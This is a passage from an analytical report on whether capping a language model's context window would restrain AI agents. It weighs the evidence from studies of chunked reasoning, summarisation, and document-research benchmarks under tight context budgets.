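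A window of 8,192 tokens can hold at most 17 kilobytes of information, and a window of a million tokens can hold about 2 megabytes. Real models can use only part of this capacity, because most possible texts are gibberish to them. Capping the window is much like removing memory from a computer. Some programs stop working, while others run for as long as before.

### Which tasks a cap blocks

What matters for a given task is its state, meaning everything about the past that should affect what happens next. Suppose that a task can reach M situations that call for different continuations, and that the system stores nothing outside the window. The window must be able to tell all of them apart, so with a vocabulary of V tokens its length N has to satisfy

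V^N ≥ M, or N ≥ log M / log V.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how small N can be for a very long task. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. But each disk is on one of three pegs, so there are only 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, positions. Two tokens could record any of them in a perfectly efficient code.

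*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve this puzzle with separate calls for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and allowed a reply of at most 750 tokens. A context cap low enough to prevent this would have made the model unusable.

A cap blocks tasks whose state is large and can't be compressed. Comparing two 300-page reports word for word is impossible in a 50,000-token window if the system sees each report only once. If it can reread them, it can compare them a page at a time, which needs very little memory. So whether a cap blocks a task can depend on what the system has access to as well as on the task.

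Limiting working memory does not separate reasoning from agency, because both include tasks that need little memory and tasks that may need a lot. An agent processing ten thousand invoices needs to keep only its instructions and perhaps a running total, and a Sudoku search, which is pure reasoning, also needs little memory. A proof in which every step draws on dozens of earlier results may need a lot, as may an agent revising a timetable in which each change affects hundreds of others. If anything, agents need less working memory, because the state of their work is often stored outside the window, as a half-repaired program is stored on disk.

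### What the theorems leave out

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Li and Wang set their weights by hand. In the PENCIL, Sudoku and knapsack experiments, a program that could already solve the problem generated the training examples, including exactly what to keep and what to delete. Nobody can write such a program for an open scientific question, where it may be unclear for weeks which results will matter. Brösamle and Eckstein also point out that transformers are hard to train even on some finite automata that they can represent in theory.

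Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) give a more encouraging example in *Planning with Transformers*, though still on problems with known solution methods. They trained small models to plan one step at a time from an input of roughly constant size. The models solved over 99% of new problems in two stack-rearranging puzzles. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 15 disks, they averaged 92% when their training left out some of the instructions they needed, and most failures came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers.

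The theorems also assume that the model never makes a mistake. At an error rate of one in a thousand per move, the chance of getting through the 20-disk puzzle without an error is about 10^−456. Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by sampling several answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the vote succeeds with probability at least

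1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a vote fails about once in a billion moves, and the whole puzzle fails about once in a thousand attempts. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. The model was wrong more than half the time on a few hard moves, and because each call included only the current position, later calls couldn't detect the error. Voting never solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, even though the solution is only 195 moves long. When the model also looked eight moves ahead and compared predictions from neighbouring positions, it succeeded 76% of the time. Some extra context therefore helped even though the puzzle's state was tiny.

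Too much context causes errors as well. Futuhi and Sturtevant proved that, under their assumptions, the error rate per step stays constant if the model sees only relevant text, but rises towards that of random guessing as irrelevant text accumulates. That prediction is too pessimistic for current models, which can find facts in millions of tokens. Still, Pushkin and Abbé found that giving a model one step at a time generally worked better than letting it write the whole solution in one context. On tasks with a small state, a cap might push users to run agents in a way that makes them more reliable over long tasks.

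## How much context long chains of thought need

A context cap doesn't weaken reasoning if the model's chain of thought fits within it, or if the model can reason well with only part of that chain in context. Many chains of thought are now too long for a short window, but several groups have trained small models to reason for 100,000 tokens or more in windows of 8,000 to about 20,000 tokens, with little or no drop in performance on contest problems.

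### How long models reason

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek measured how many tokens several leading models output per question, on average. Most of these tokens are reasoning. The figures below are in thousands.

| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school contest maths) | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 31 | 18 | 27 | 45 |
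| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13 | 13 | 16 | 27 |
| Codeforces (contest programming) | 29 | 22 | 42 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15 | 15 | 21 | 35 |

A 32K window would hold the average attempt by GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro on all of these tests, though GPT-5's average attempt at olympiad maths would barely fit. An 8K window would cut off most attempts on every test except the science questions.

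Averages understate how many tokens the hardest problems need, and those are the problems on which a developer would most want to protect performance. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) reports that a small model solved some AIME problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu et al., 2026) reports that a model with four billion parameters was still more accurate with up to 512,000 tokens per problem than with half as many. OpenAI's limit of 128,000 tokens per answer for GPT-6.2 Astra is also far above the averages given earlier.

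Some of this length is unnecessary. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on the olympiad questions using 18,000 tokens, while V3.2-Speciale needed 45,000 to score 84.5%. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that two reasoning models with four billion parameters often filled the whole window without answering. The report limits reasoning to 32K tokens, which it describes as generous but arbitrary. A context cap would lose nothing by cutting off attempts that would never produce an answer.

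### Why reinforcement learning makes reasoning longer

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, so extra length carries no penalty. The model succeeds more often when it checks its work, finds a mistake and tries another approach, so training strengthens those habits. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) likewise credits large-scale reinforcement learning with producing self-verification and repeated refinement, both of which add tokens.

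In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output across four tests from 12,100 to 14,450 tokens, and its accuracy from 41.7% to 47.3%. On GPQA, though, output grew by almost half while accuracy rose only from 29.4% to 29.8%.

Developers can instead shorten a model's reasoning by penalising length. DeepSeek did this when training V3.2 and relaxed the penalty for Speciale. Speciale's Codeforces rating was 2701, against 2386 for V3.2, but it wrote almost twice as much. Yan and colleagues nearly halved the length of another model's reasoning by also rewarding efficiency, but its average accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

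A maximum length during training also acts as a penalty, because an unfinished attempt gets no reward. Wu and colleagues explain that a model trained this way learns to stop before the limit and tends to become repetitive if it continues past it. A context cap during reinforcement learning would therefore teach the model to reason more briefly, and raising the cap afterwards might not undo that.

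### Evidence that a short window weakens reasoning

In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether long-context ability helps a model learn to reason. They made six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has an 8K window, by multiplying its RoPE base, the constant that sets how far its position signals stretch. They then fine-tuned each version on about 20,000 maths solutions of up to 8K tokens and, separately, on about 20,000 of 8K to 16K tokens, all written by DeepSeek-R1.

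The table gives the average score of the two fine-tuned models on MATH500, a set of 500 contest problems. The needle score measures how well the model, before fine-tuning, finds a fact planted in up to 32K tokens of text.

| RoPE base multiplied by | Effective context length | Needle score | MATH500 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9K | 0 | 54.80 |
| 4 | 21K | 3.75 | 56.98 |
| 8 | 29K | 58.30 | 57.68 |
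| 16 | 32K | 77.05 | 59.36 |
| 32 | 21K | 58.86 | 57.90 |
| 64 | 17K | 35.00 | 57.82 |

The version with the longest effective context also reasoned best. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the versions on science and programming instead, multiplying the original base by sixteen raised the GPQA score from 37.27 to 41.92 and the LiveCodeBench score from 25.34 to 32.27. Scores also rose on MMLU-STEM, which has short questions.

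Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with a 4K context window, gained the most. Yang and colleagues extended the window by multiplying the model's RoPE base by 16 and blending its weights with those of a related million-token model. After the same fine-tuning, the extended model averaged 28.00 on three years of AIME problems, compared with 15.00 for the original. Changing the base alone produced most of the improvement, raising the average to 26.67.

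These results show that a very short window can badly damage reasoning, but they give little reason to think that a 32K cap would. Yang and colleagues' unmodified Llama model could reliably use about 9K tokens, but after they fine-tuned it, its answers averaged 12K, more than it could keep track of. With its original 4K window, the Qwen model scored lower on AIME after training on long solutions than on short ones (13.8 against 16.2), but with an extended window it scored higher after training on the long ones (29.3 against 26.7). A model seems to need a window at least as long as the reasoning it learns to produce. None of the training solutions exceeded 16K tokens, so the experiments can't show whether a window several times longer would help with harder problems.

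The needle score is also a poor guide to reasoning. Multiplying Llama's base by four raised the score only from 0 to 3.75 but produced nearly half of the total improvement on MATH500. Multiplying it by 64 gave about the same accuracy as multiplying it by eight, despite a much lower needle score. Differences of a point or so on 500 problems could easily be due to chance, so the peak at a factor of 16 may be less sharp than it looks.

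Reasoning did not keep improving as context length grew. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues blended a 32K Qwen model with a related million-token model in different proportions. Some blends reasoned well, but the pure million-token model used its context less effectively and reasoned worse.

The models were also small. The largest, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, and its MATH500 score rose only from 88.62 to 89.90. Phi-4 already had a needle score of 52 before any change, so its context window was probably less of a constraint.

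Yang and colleagues also compared published models and found that those with 32K context windows averaged 43.3 on AIME, while those with 128K windows averaged 49.5. This comparison is weak because the models had different training data. Scores within the 128K group ranged from 14.7 to 74.7, and one of the 32K models scored 64.0, above the 128K average.

### Delethink: long reasoning in 8K chunks

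A model doesn't have to keep all of a long chain of thought in its context window. Much of it is failed attempts and routine calculation that the model will never need again. Aghajohari and colleagues make use of this in a method called Delethink.

1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to 8K tokens.
2. If it has not finished, the software clears the window, then puts back the question and the last 4K tokens of reasoning. It also keeps the first hundred tokens of reasoning, which may contain a plan.
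3. The model continues for up to 4K more tokens.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of chunks.

If C is the chunk size, m the carryover and I the largest number of chunks, the model can write up to

C + (I − 1)(C − m) tokens.

With C = 8K and m = 4K, five chunks allow 24K tokens of reasoning and 23 chunks allow 96K. The window only has to hold the question and one chunk at a time.

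Reinforcement learning rewards the whole sequence of chunks if the final answer is right, so the model learns to put whatever it still needs near the end of each chunk, without being told to write a summary.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the same model trained to reason in one 24K window. Delethink did better on three sets of contest maths problems and matched or slightly beat ordinary reasoning on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. A third version, trained to reason in one 8K window without carryover, scored 5.5 points lower than Delethink. The model needed to reason for more than 8K tokens, but could do so while seeing at most 8K at once.

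The difference grew when the models could exceed the 24K tokens allowed in training. The ordinary model stopped improving, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128K. After 150 further training steps with a 96K limit, the Delethink model solved 49% of the 2024 AIME problems, using 36,000 tokens on average.

Chunks can be too small. In training, 4K chunks did slightly worse than 8K, and 2K chunks did clearly worse, although the model still improved.

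Larger models can already work this way to some extent. Aghajohari and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in chunks without extra training. The models recovered most of their usual accuracy with 16K chunks but did noticeably worse with 8K chunks. GPT-OSS solved 161 GPQA questions in chunks and 159 in one window, counting a question as solved when most attempts gave the right answer.

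The researchers also looked for a task on which Delethink would fail, and chose crosswords because a model has to remember every word it has filled in. Chunked reasoning did about as well as ordinary reasoning on 7-by-7 grids but fell behind on 14-by-14 grids. This fits the theory that the memory a task needs matters more than the number of steps. Contest maths may make the method look better than it is, since a few intermediate results are often enough to continue.

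### What short windows save

Suppose a model reasons for 96,000 tokens. In one window, attention has to deal with about

96,000² = 9.2 billion pairs of tokens.

Twelve separate chunks of 8,000 tokens would have

12 × 8,000² = 768 million pairs,

which is a twelfth as many. However, the chunks would then have nothing in common except the question. Because Delethink carries over half of each chunk, it needs 23 chunks to produce 96,000 tokens of reasoning:

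23 × 8,000² = 1.47 billion pairs.

This is still less than a sixth of the attention work needed with a single window. The KV cache also holds only about 8,000 tokens at a time instead of 96,000, so a processor can handle many more problems at once.

The saving on the whole training run is smaller, because the rest of the network does the same work for each token however long the window is, and the model processes the carried-over tokens twice. At 24K tokens of reasoning, each training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 with ordinary reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of about 96K tokens would take 7 months on one H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months with ordinary reasoning. At a million tokens, they calculate that Delethink would need one-seventeenth as much computation.

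Savings like these give developers a reason to teach models to work in short windows, whether or not anyone wants a context cap. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes a model already trained this way. Its developers combined fixed-size chunks with a method that repeatedly merges several candidate solutions, and they included the merging step in training.

### Carrying a summary instead

Delethink keeps the most recent text, which may leave out an important result from much earlier. *InftyThink* (2025) introduced an alternative in which the model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and continues from only the question and the summary. The model learned this by imitating examples. In InftyThink+, Yan and colleagues added reinforcement learning, so the model also learned when to summarise and what to keep. In Reasoning Cache, by Wu and colleagues, the model reasons for up to 16K tokens and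 then writes a summary of about 2K.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models divide their reasoning into blocks, which average about 1,150 tokens in the training data, and replace each block with a summary of about 194 tokens. Earlier summaries stay in the context, so it still grows, but at roughly a sixth of the usual rate. At that rate, 96,000 tokens of reasoning would leave about 16,000 tokens of summaries.

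The table compares the accuracy of these methods with that of ordinary reasoning in one window.

| Source | Model size | Test | With summaries | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 38.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | 4 billion | AIME 2024 | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | AIME 2025 | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | HMMT, November 2025 | 66.3% | 62.5% |
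| Kontonis and colleagues | 8 billion | AIME 2026 | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| Kontonis and colleagues | 32 billion | AIME 2026 | 72.6% | 75.2% |

Summaries greatly helped the smallest model, but they gave little benefit at four billion parameters, and the largest model did slightly worse with them. Some of these comparisons were made under unequal conditions. Wu and colleagues gave their model up to 192,000 tokens on these two tests and compared it with a specialised reasoning model limited to 81,000. The 32-billion-parameter MEMENTO model did not receive the reinforcement learning with summaries that brought the smaller one close to its original score. Some of its 2.6-point loss also came from the fine-tuning data. When Kontonis and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the original solutions without summaries, it scored 74.1%.

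The skill of working from summaries can carry over from mathematics to science. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on maths problems, but it scored 34.1% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 25.7% for the specialised reasoning model. They also tested the trained model on maths problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. With 16 attempts of up to 256,000 tokens each, the trained model solved almost 35% of these problems. The original model solved 20% using the same summarising procedure without the training.

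Very short windows still hurt performance. Before any special training, the model in Reasoning Cache did as well with 8K tokens between summaries as with 16K, but much worse with 4K. The 4K limit cut off nearly half of its attempts before they reached an answer, and the summaries then contained too little progress to build on. When Yan and colleagues trained with limits of 4K, 6K and 8K, the longer limits generally gave better results.

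Kontonis and colleagues found another possible drawback. Their software deletes each block of reasoning but keeps the KV cache entries for its summary, which the model computed while the block was still in context. Those entries hold information that is missing from the summary's text. When the researchers recomputed them from the summaries alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 15 points. Carrying only text between windows is therefore risky with a model trained as MEMENTO's were. The result doesn't show that text is inadequate in general, because Delethink, InftyThink+ and Reasoning Cache carry only text and train the model to work from it.

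Keeping the reasoning out of the context entirely has had mixed results. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write short thoughts while reading a question and compress them into a fixed-size internal state, which adds nothing to the context. This method solved 42% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 60.5% for ordinary chain of thought. It matched chain of thought on questions that required combining two facts, and did better at tracking changing values through sequences longer than those in training.

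### The same skill keeps an agent going

For contest problems, then, a cap of around 16K might reduce accuracy only slightly if the model reasons in chunks. Without chunking, the same cap would cut off a typical attempt on most of the harder tests. So a developer who wanted a low cap would have to train the model to carry its progress from one window to the next, or at least run it in software that does so.

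An agent needs the same ability when its context window fills up. The reasoning model has to keep a record of which approaches have failed, what it has established and what it was about to try, just as an agent repairing a program has to record which files it has changed, which tests still fail and what it planned to do next. If training makes a model better at preserving its progress on a reasoning problem, it may well make it better at preserving its progress on an agent's task.

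None of these experiments tested that transfer on agents that use tools, but there is some evidence for it. Wu and colleagues found that their trained model also made better use of other procedures that feed earlier work back to a model, including ones it had not trained on. DeepSeek's search agent improved from 51.4 to 67.6 on a test of difficult web research when software deleted the agent's old tool calls each time the context window was nearly full.

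The developer could try to avoid the problem by not training the model to reason in chunks. A low cap would then weaken reasoning more, and leaving out the training might not restrain agents much, because GPT-OSS-120B could already reason in chunks without it. The developer could instead teach the skill only on mathematics and hope it stays there, but the gains on FrontierScience suggest that it spreads at least to other kinds of reasoning.

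A provider that keeps its model on its own servers could also run the chunks internally. A user would send a short question and get an answer after 100,000 tokens of reasoning, while the window available to the user stayed small. This would preserve long reasoning without requiring users to build anything. But the carryover in Delethink is ordinary text, and an agent's harness could put similar text into the next short question.

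## How much context document analysis and scientific work need

Contest problems are short, so nearly all the text in the context window is the model's own reasoning, which it can be trained to condense. In document work, most of the text comes from outside the model, and it may not be clear in advance which parts matter. How much a context cap hurts performance therefore depends on whether the model can find those parts without having the whole text in context at once.

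### How long the material is

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) includes a question for AI agents about citations among three machine learning papers. The papers total 138,000 characters, or about 12,000 tokens each at just under four characters per token. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) profiles 2,485 tasks that experts wrote about real professional documents. The median legal task covers 30 pages and the longest covers 382, or about 18,000 and 230,000 tokens at 450 words a page.

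The table also includes three larger bodies of text. Its token estimates are based on 50 papers of the same length for the literature review and ten tokens per line for the program. The archive is the US Treasury's accounts since 1793, which NVIDIA used in an experiment described below.

| Material | Tokens of text | 32K windows needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | 12,000 | 1 |
| Legal document, 30 pages | 18,000 | 1 |
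| Legal document, 382 pages | 230,000 | 8 |
| Literature review, 50 papers | 600,000 | 19 |
| Program, 500,000 lines | 5 million | 157 |
| Archive, 120,000 pages | 72 million | 2,250 |

The program and the archive are too big even for a million-token window, so a model has to search them with or without a cap. A cap matters most for material between about 30,000 and a million tokens long, which includes long contracts, sets of reports and most literature reviews.

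Images make documents longer still. About a third of the tasks in Mehta and colleagues' collection depend mainly on charts, drawings or maps. When they gave models the extracted text of each document with up to 16 page images, the inputs for their 100 test tasks ranged from 6,000 to 240,000 tokens, with a median of 87,000, and only 12 were under 32K.

### Three ways of using a long text

Two questions about equally long texts can make very different demands. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, describe the difference with three quantities. Suppose a text has L tokens, of which S contain evidence for the answer, and the stretch from the first piece of evidence to the last covers H tokens. Then

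scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S).

Dispersion is 0 if all the evidence is in one block and 1 if it runs from the beginning of the text to the end. The third quantity, reasoning depth, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

In a text of 100,000 tokens with two relevant passages of 300 tokens each, 40,000 tokens apart, the scope is 0.6% and the dispersion is 0.40. Questions in the benchmark that Qin and colleagues built from 6,550 existing questions are typically similar, with a median text length of 103,000 tokens and a median scope of 0.66%. With so little of the text relevant, a model could in principle search for the evidence and leave out the rest, though how well that works depends on the question.

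Finding a single fact is easy with a small context window when the question contains the words to search for. One of Belcak and colleagues' questions asks the agent to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of New Guinea, using a grammar about a million characters long. The agent searched the file for a word from the sentence, got a line number and read 36 of the grammar's 19,000 lines, then a little more around them.

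Combining many facts is harder, because the search has to find all of them. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested a common method that cuts documents into short chunks and retrieves those most similar to the question. It found at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than it found every chunk the answer needed. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a search finds each fact with probability p, and the searches are independent, it finds all n facts with probability

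pⁿ.

If a search finds each needed fact with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it has a 66% chance of finding all the facts when there are four and an 8% chance when there are 24. Splitting a document into chunks also loses information about where each chunk came from. A paragraph cut from a paper doesn't include the authors' names, so a search for what "Smith et al." found may miss it.

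A model with a small window can also go through the documents one at a time and take notes. This works well if the task makes clear what to record. To count how many of 50 papers used a control group, the model needs only a running total, as in the earlier invoice example.

The hardest case is when a model can't tell until late which details matter. Suppose it is reviewing 50 papers on a blood test, and the 43rd suggests that the results depend on how warm the samples were. The first 42 papers give the temperature, but the model's notes don't, because nothing had suggested that it mattered. A model with all the papers in its context window can look back at them, but one with a short window has to reread about 500,000 tokens or search for "temperature", which could miss papers that use a different word.

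The model can reread a document, but the more serious risk is that it never notices a pattern. If the pattern shows up only when two minor details are side by side, and neither is in the notes, the model has no reason to go back and look.

*AgentLongBench* (2026) gives some evidence of this problem. Its agents solve puzzles in which every earlier clue restricts the answer. Models with the whole history in their context generally did better than the same models with retrieval or a separate memory system. One memory system was slightly ahead at 32K tokens but fell behind as the history grew. *AgentLongBench* attributes the weaker results to retrieval that left out clues and so broke the chain of deductions.

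### Accuracy falls as the window fills

Models often don't use all of a full context window well, which weakens the argument against a cap. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 11 models at several context lengths and found that their average accuracy fell by 23.9 percentage points between 32K and 200K tokens. Accuracy fell fastest on questions that required combining information from several documents.

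Stronger models have largely solved the simpler tests. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored about 95% on RULER at nearly every length tested. But on OOLONG-synth, which requires adding up information from the whole text, its score fell from 0.718 on the shortest documents to 0.479 on the longest.

Models also differ widely at the longest lengths. Early in 2026, R&D World reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 26.3% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can tell apart several similar passages in a long conversation. *GraphNIAH* (2026), which asks questions about networks of connected facts, found a gentler decline in a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It scored 71% at 200,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%.

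Qin and colleagues' results help explain the variation. Within each type of task, they compared texts at the 75th percentile of length with texts at the 25th. Scores on the longer texts were 1.1 points lower when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points lower when it was scattered. Both differences are small. A similar increase in reasoning depth was associated with a drop of 1.6 points, about the same as for the increase in length.

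*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on problems that fit easily in their context windows. Most models' accuracy still dropped sharply once the answer took more than about ten dependent steps. GPT-5.5 did well up to 16 steps. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was close to chance at 22 steps.

Real documents combine all these difficulties. About 71% of the tasks in Mehta and colleagues' collection need at least two reasoning steps, and 12% need ten or more. Typical mistakes include misreading a chart and ignoring a footnote that changes what a table means. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, met every requirement on its first attempt in 38.5% of the tasks. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so that figure is probably out of date.

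Length was not the main obstacle there either. Mehta and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Kimi-K2.7, on 1,465 of the tasks, which raised its score on the 100 test tasks from 11.0% to 24.5%. The trained model scored 30.3% on inputs over 128K and 12.5% on those under 32K, though those groups had only 19 and 12 tasks. Splitting a long document to fit a cap would not have made the charts easier to read.

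### Reading through a small window

If models use long contexts poorly, a cap could help by making them choose what to read. Belcak and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They stored the documents as files, and an agent searched them and read up to 8,000 characters at a time. When the context neared its limit, the model compacted it. The table compares scores without a cap and with a cap of 16K tokens.

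| Test | Material | Opus 4.5, no limit | Opus 4.5, 16K | GPT-5.6 Sol, no limit | GPT-5.6 Sol, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Documents, dialogues and code | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | Sets of reports, legal cases or papers | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Sets of documents, about 100K tokens | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| FRAMES | 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |

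These are strong results for a 16K window, and some of the questions require combining evidence from several complete documents. On every test, at least half of the questions needed at most one compaction at this limit, because the agent read only small parts of the documents. Similarly, *SagaScale* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about whole novels fell as the books got longer, but fell least for agents that searched the text.

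The large gains are partly due to the model writing more when it works as an agent, not only to the shorter context. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 wrote about 190 tokens per question when it had the full text in its window and about 4,200 as an agent, which gave it far more room to reason. On LongBench v2, it wrote about the same amount either way, and its score hardly changed. FRAMES is the best test of the limit itself, because the models worked as agents both with and without the limit. All four limits tested, from 16K to 48K, lowered both models' scores by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

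So a very low cap may lower document analysis scores by only a few points, provided the model can work as an agent. Belcak and colleagues similarly observe that any task with a long input can become a task with many steps if the harness stores the input and gives the model a tool for reading it selectively. To protect document work this way, a developer would have to keep the model good at calling tools and searching files. Those skills, like reasoning in chunks, also help an agent keep working under the cap.

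A person who pastes a document into a chat gets none of this help. With a 32K cap, 88 of Mehta and colleagues' 100 test inputs would not fit, and the user would have to cut them down or find software to search them. The cap would therefore inconvenience ordinary readers before anyone who builds agents.

### NVIDIA's test of context budgets

The most direct comparison of document work and engineering comes from NVIDIA. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (November 2026), Devoto, Vem and colleagues ran four models on both kinds of task with context budgets from 8K to 512K tokens. Each budget was a hard limit on what the harness could send the model in one request.

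The document test was OfficeQA Pro v2, which has 90 questions on the Treasury archive. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, a question requires evidence from 6.7 documents on average and 24 at most. One question is how fast spending on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, grew between 1990 and 1994. The agent must find the figure in five annual statements, use the latest revision for each year and fit a straight line to the results. The engineering test was MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions in which the agent inspects data, writes and debugs code, and submits predictions.

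Devoto and colleagues compared two ways of staying within the budget. With automatic compaction, the harness summarised the history when the context was 80% full, keeping the original instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. With self-management, the model saw how full its context was and chose which events to replace with a summary. It was instructed to wait until the context was 85% full. The harness archived the original events so that the model could retrieve them. If a request still exceeded the budget, the harness dropped the oldest events and tried again. After three failures, the answer counted as wrong.

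Devoto and colleagues give these scores for document research:

| Model | Budget | Automatic compaction | Self-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32K | 21% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 32K | 41% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 64K | 52% | 57% |

Halving the budget from 64K to 32K lowered Kimi K3's score by 11 points with automatic compaction and 14 with self-management, a much bigger loss than Belcak and colleagues found on FRAMES at 16K. The compaction method probably explains some of the difference. The agents in the NVIDIA study retrieved long documents, and a harness that keeps the last ten events word for word can nearly fill a 32K window with them. Belcak and colleagues' agent read in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and could start again from a short summary.

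GPT-6.1 Sol's results also suggest that the software matters as much as the size of the window. With 32K of context, it scored 56% when it managed its own context and 21% with automatic compaction. The higher score is close to the 60% that Databricks reached in its best configuration with earlier models. When GPT managed its own context, each compaction typically shrank the next request to about a quarter of its size, while Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro only roughly halved theirs. A developer who tested a 32K cap with an ordinary harness could conclude that the cap had badly weakened the model, and a customer could then recover most of the loss with better software.

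Not every model could do this. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse managing its own context than with automatic compaction, though the difference disappeared when the budget was large enough. It edited its context in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models. When Devoto and colleagues warned it at 64K that space was running out, it usually gave an answer and stopped.

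Another experiment suggests that discarding text early harms document research even when there is room to keep it. Without the instruction to wait until 85% of the budget was used, Kimi first compacted its context at 29% of a 128K budget, or about 37,000 tokens. Kimi and DeepSeek, without that instruction, scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction at budgets of 128K and above. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

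On the engineering tasks, the choice between the two methods mattered much less, and only at the tightest budgets. Devoto and colleagues think this is probably because these tasks need far less context.

### Would a cap hurt document work before engineering?

The NVIDIA study suggests that a shrinking context budget would constrain document research before machine learning engineering. Belcak and colleagues' results point the same way, though the difference is small. At 16K tokens, their agents lost at most 2.2 points on three tests of programming and command-line work, compared with up to 3.1 on FRAMES. This is the opposite of what a developer needs when trying to restrain agents while protecting document analysis.

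A plausible reason is that an engineering agent has its work saved on disk and can also run the program again to check whether the last change worked. An agent answering a question about Medicare has to keep track of several figures, the year each one refers to and whether a later report revised it. It could write these to a file as well, but it would have to identify which details it will need, and it has no test to run that would reveal a forgotten footnote.

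The evidence is still thin. One question on OfficeQA Pro v2 is worth 1.1 points, and MLE-bench Lite has only 22 tasks, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. Devoto and colleagues also shrank the budget to imitate longer tasks instead of running tasks that were actually longer. Results from a competition that fits comfortably in 32K are weak evidence about an engineering project that lasts for weeks and involves hundreds of decisions. The study may have compared a document task that needs a lot of context with an engineering task that happens to need little.

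The models also worked as agents on both tasks. OfficeQA Pro v2 measures how well an agent searches an archive, so a context cap that lowered scores on it would be restraining agents, though probably not the ones developers worry about. The study doesn't show how a cap affects a model that reads one long document and answers without tools.

### What this means for scientific work

Scientific work uses texts in all three ways, so the amount of context it needs depends on the task. Looking up a melting point needs very little, and apparently so does running machine learning experiments of the size found in MLE-bench Lite. A 32K window can hold a 12,000-token paper and leave 20,000 tokens for reasoning about it, which is more than GPT-5 used on average for the expert questions discussed in the previous section.

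Comparing papers is more demanding. SciTrek, one source of questions in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, tests how well models count, aggregate and compare information across collections of scientific articles. Questions that combined widely scattered evidence with deep reasoning had the lowest scores, 8 points below the models' average on the same tasks, and SciTrek supplied 62% of them. When Qin and colleagues excluded SciTrek, most of the extra difficulty of deep questions disappeared. Models therefore have the most trouble with long contexts when comparing papers, which is what a literature review needs long contexts for, and a better long-context model would help more with this work than current scores suggest.

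These benchmarks probably understate how much a cap would hinder research. The person or program that wrote each question already knew the answer, and the wording usually hints at what to look for. A scientist reading about a new field often has no such question yet. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context, and open-ended reading is a likely candidate.

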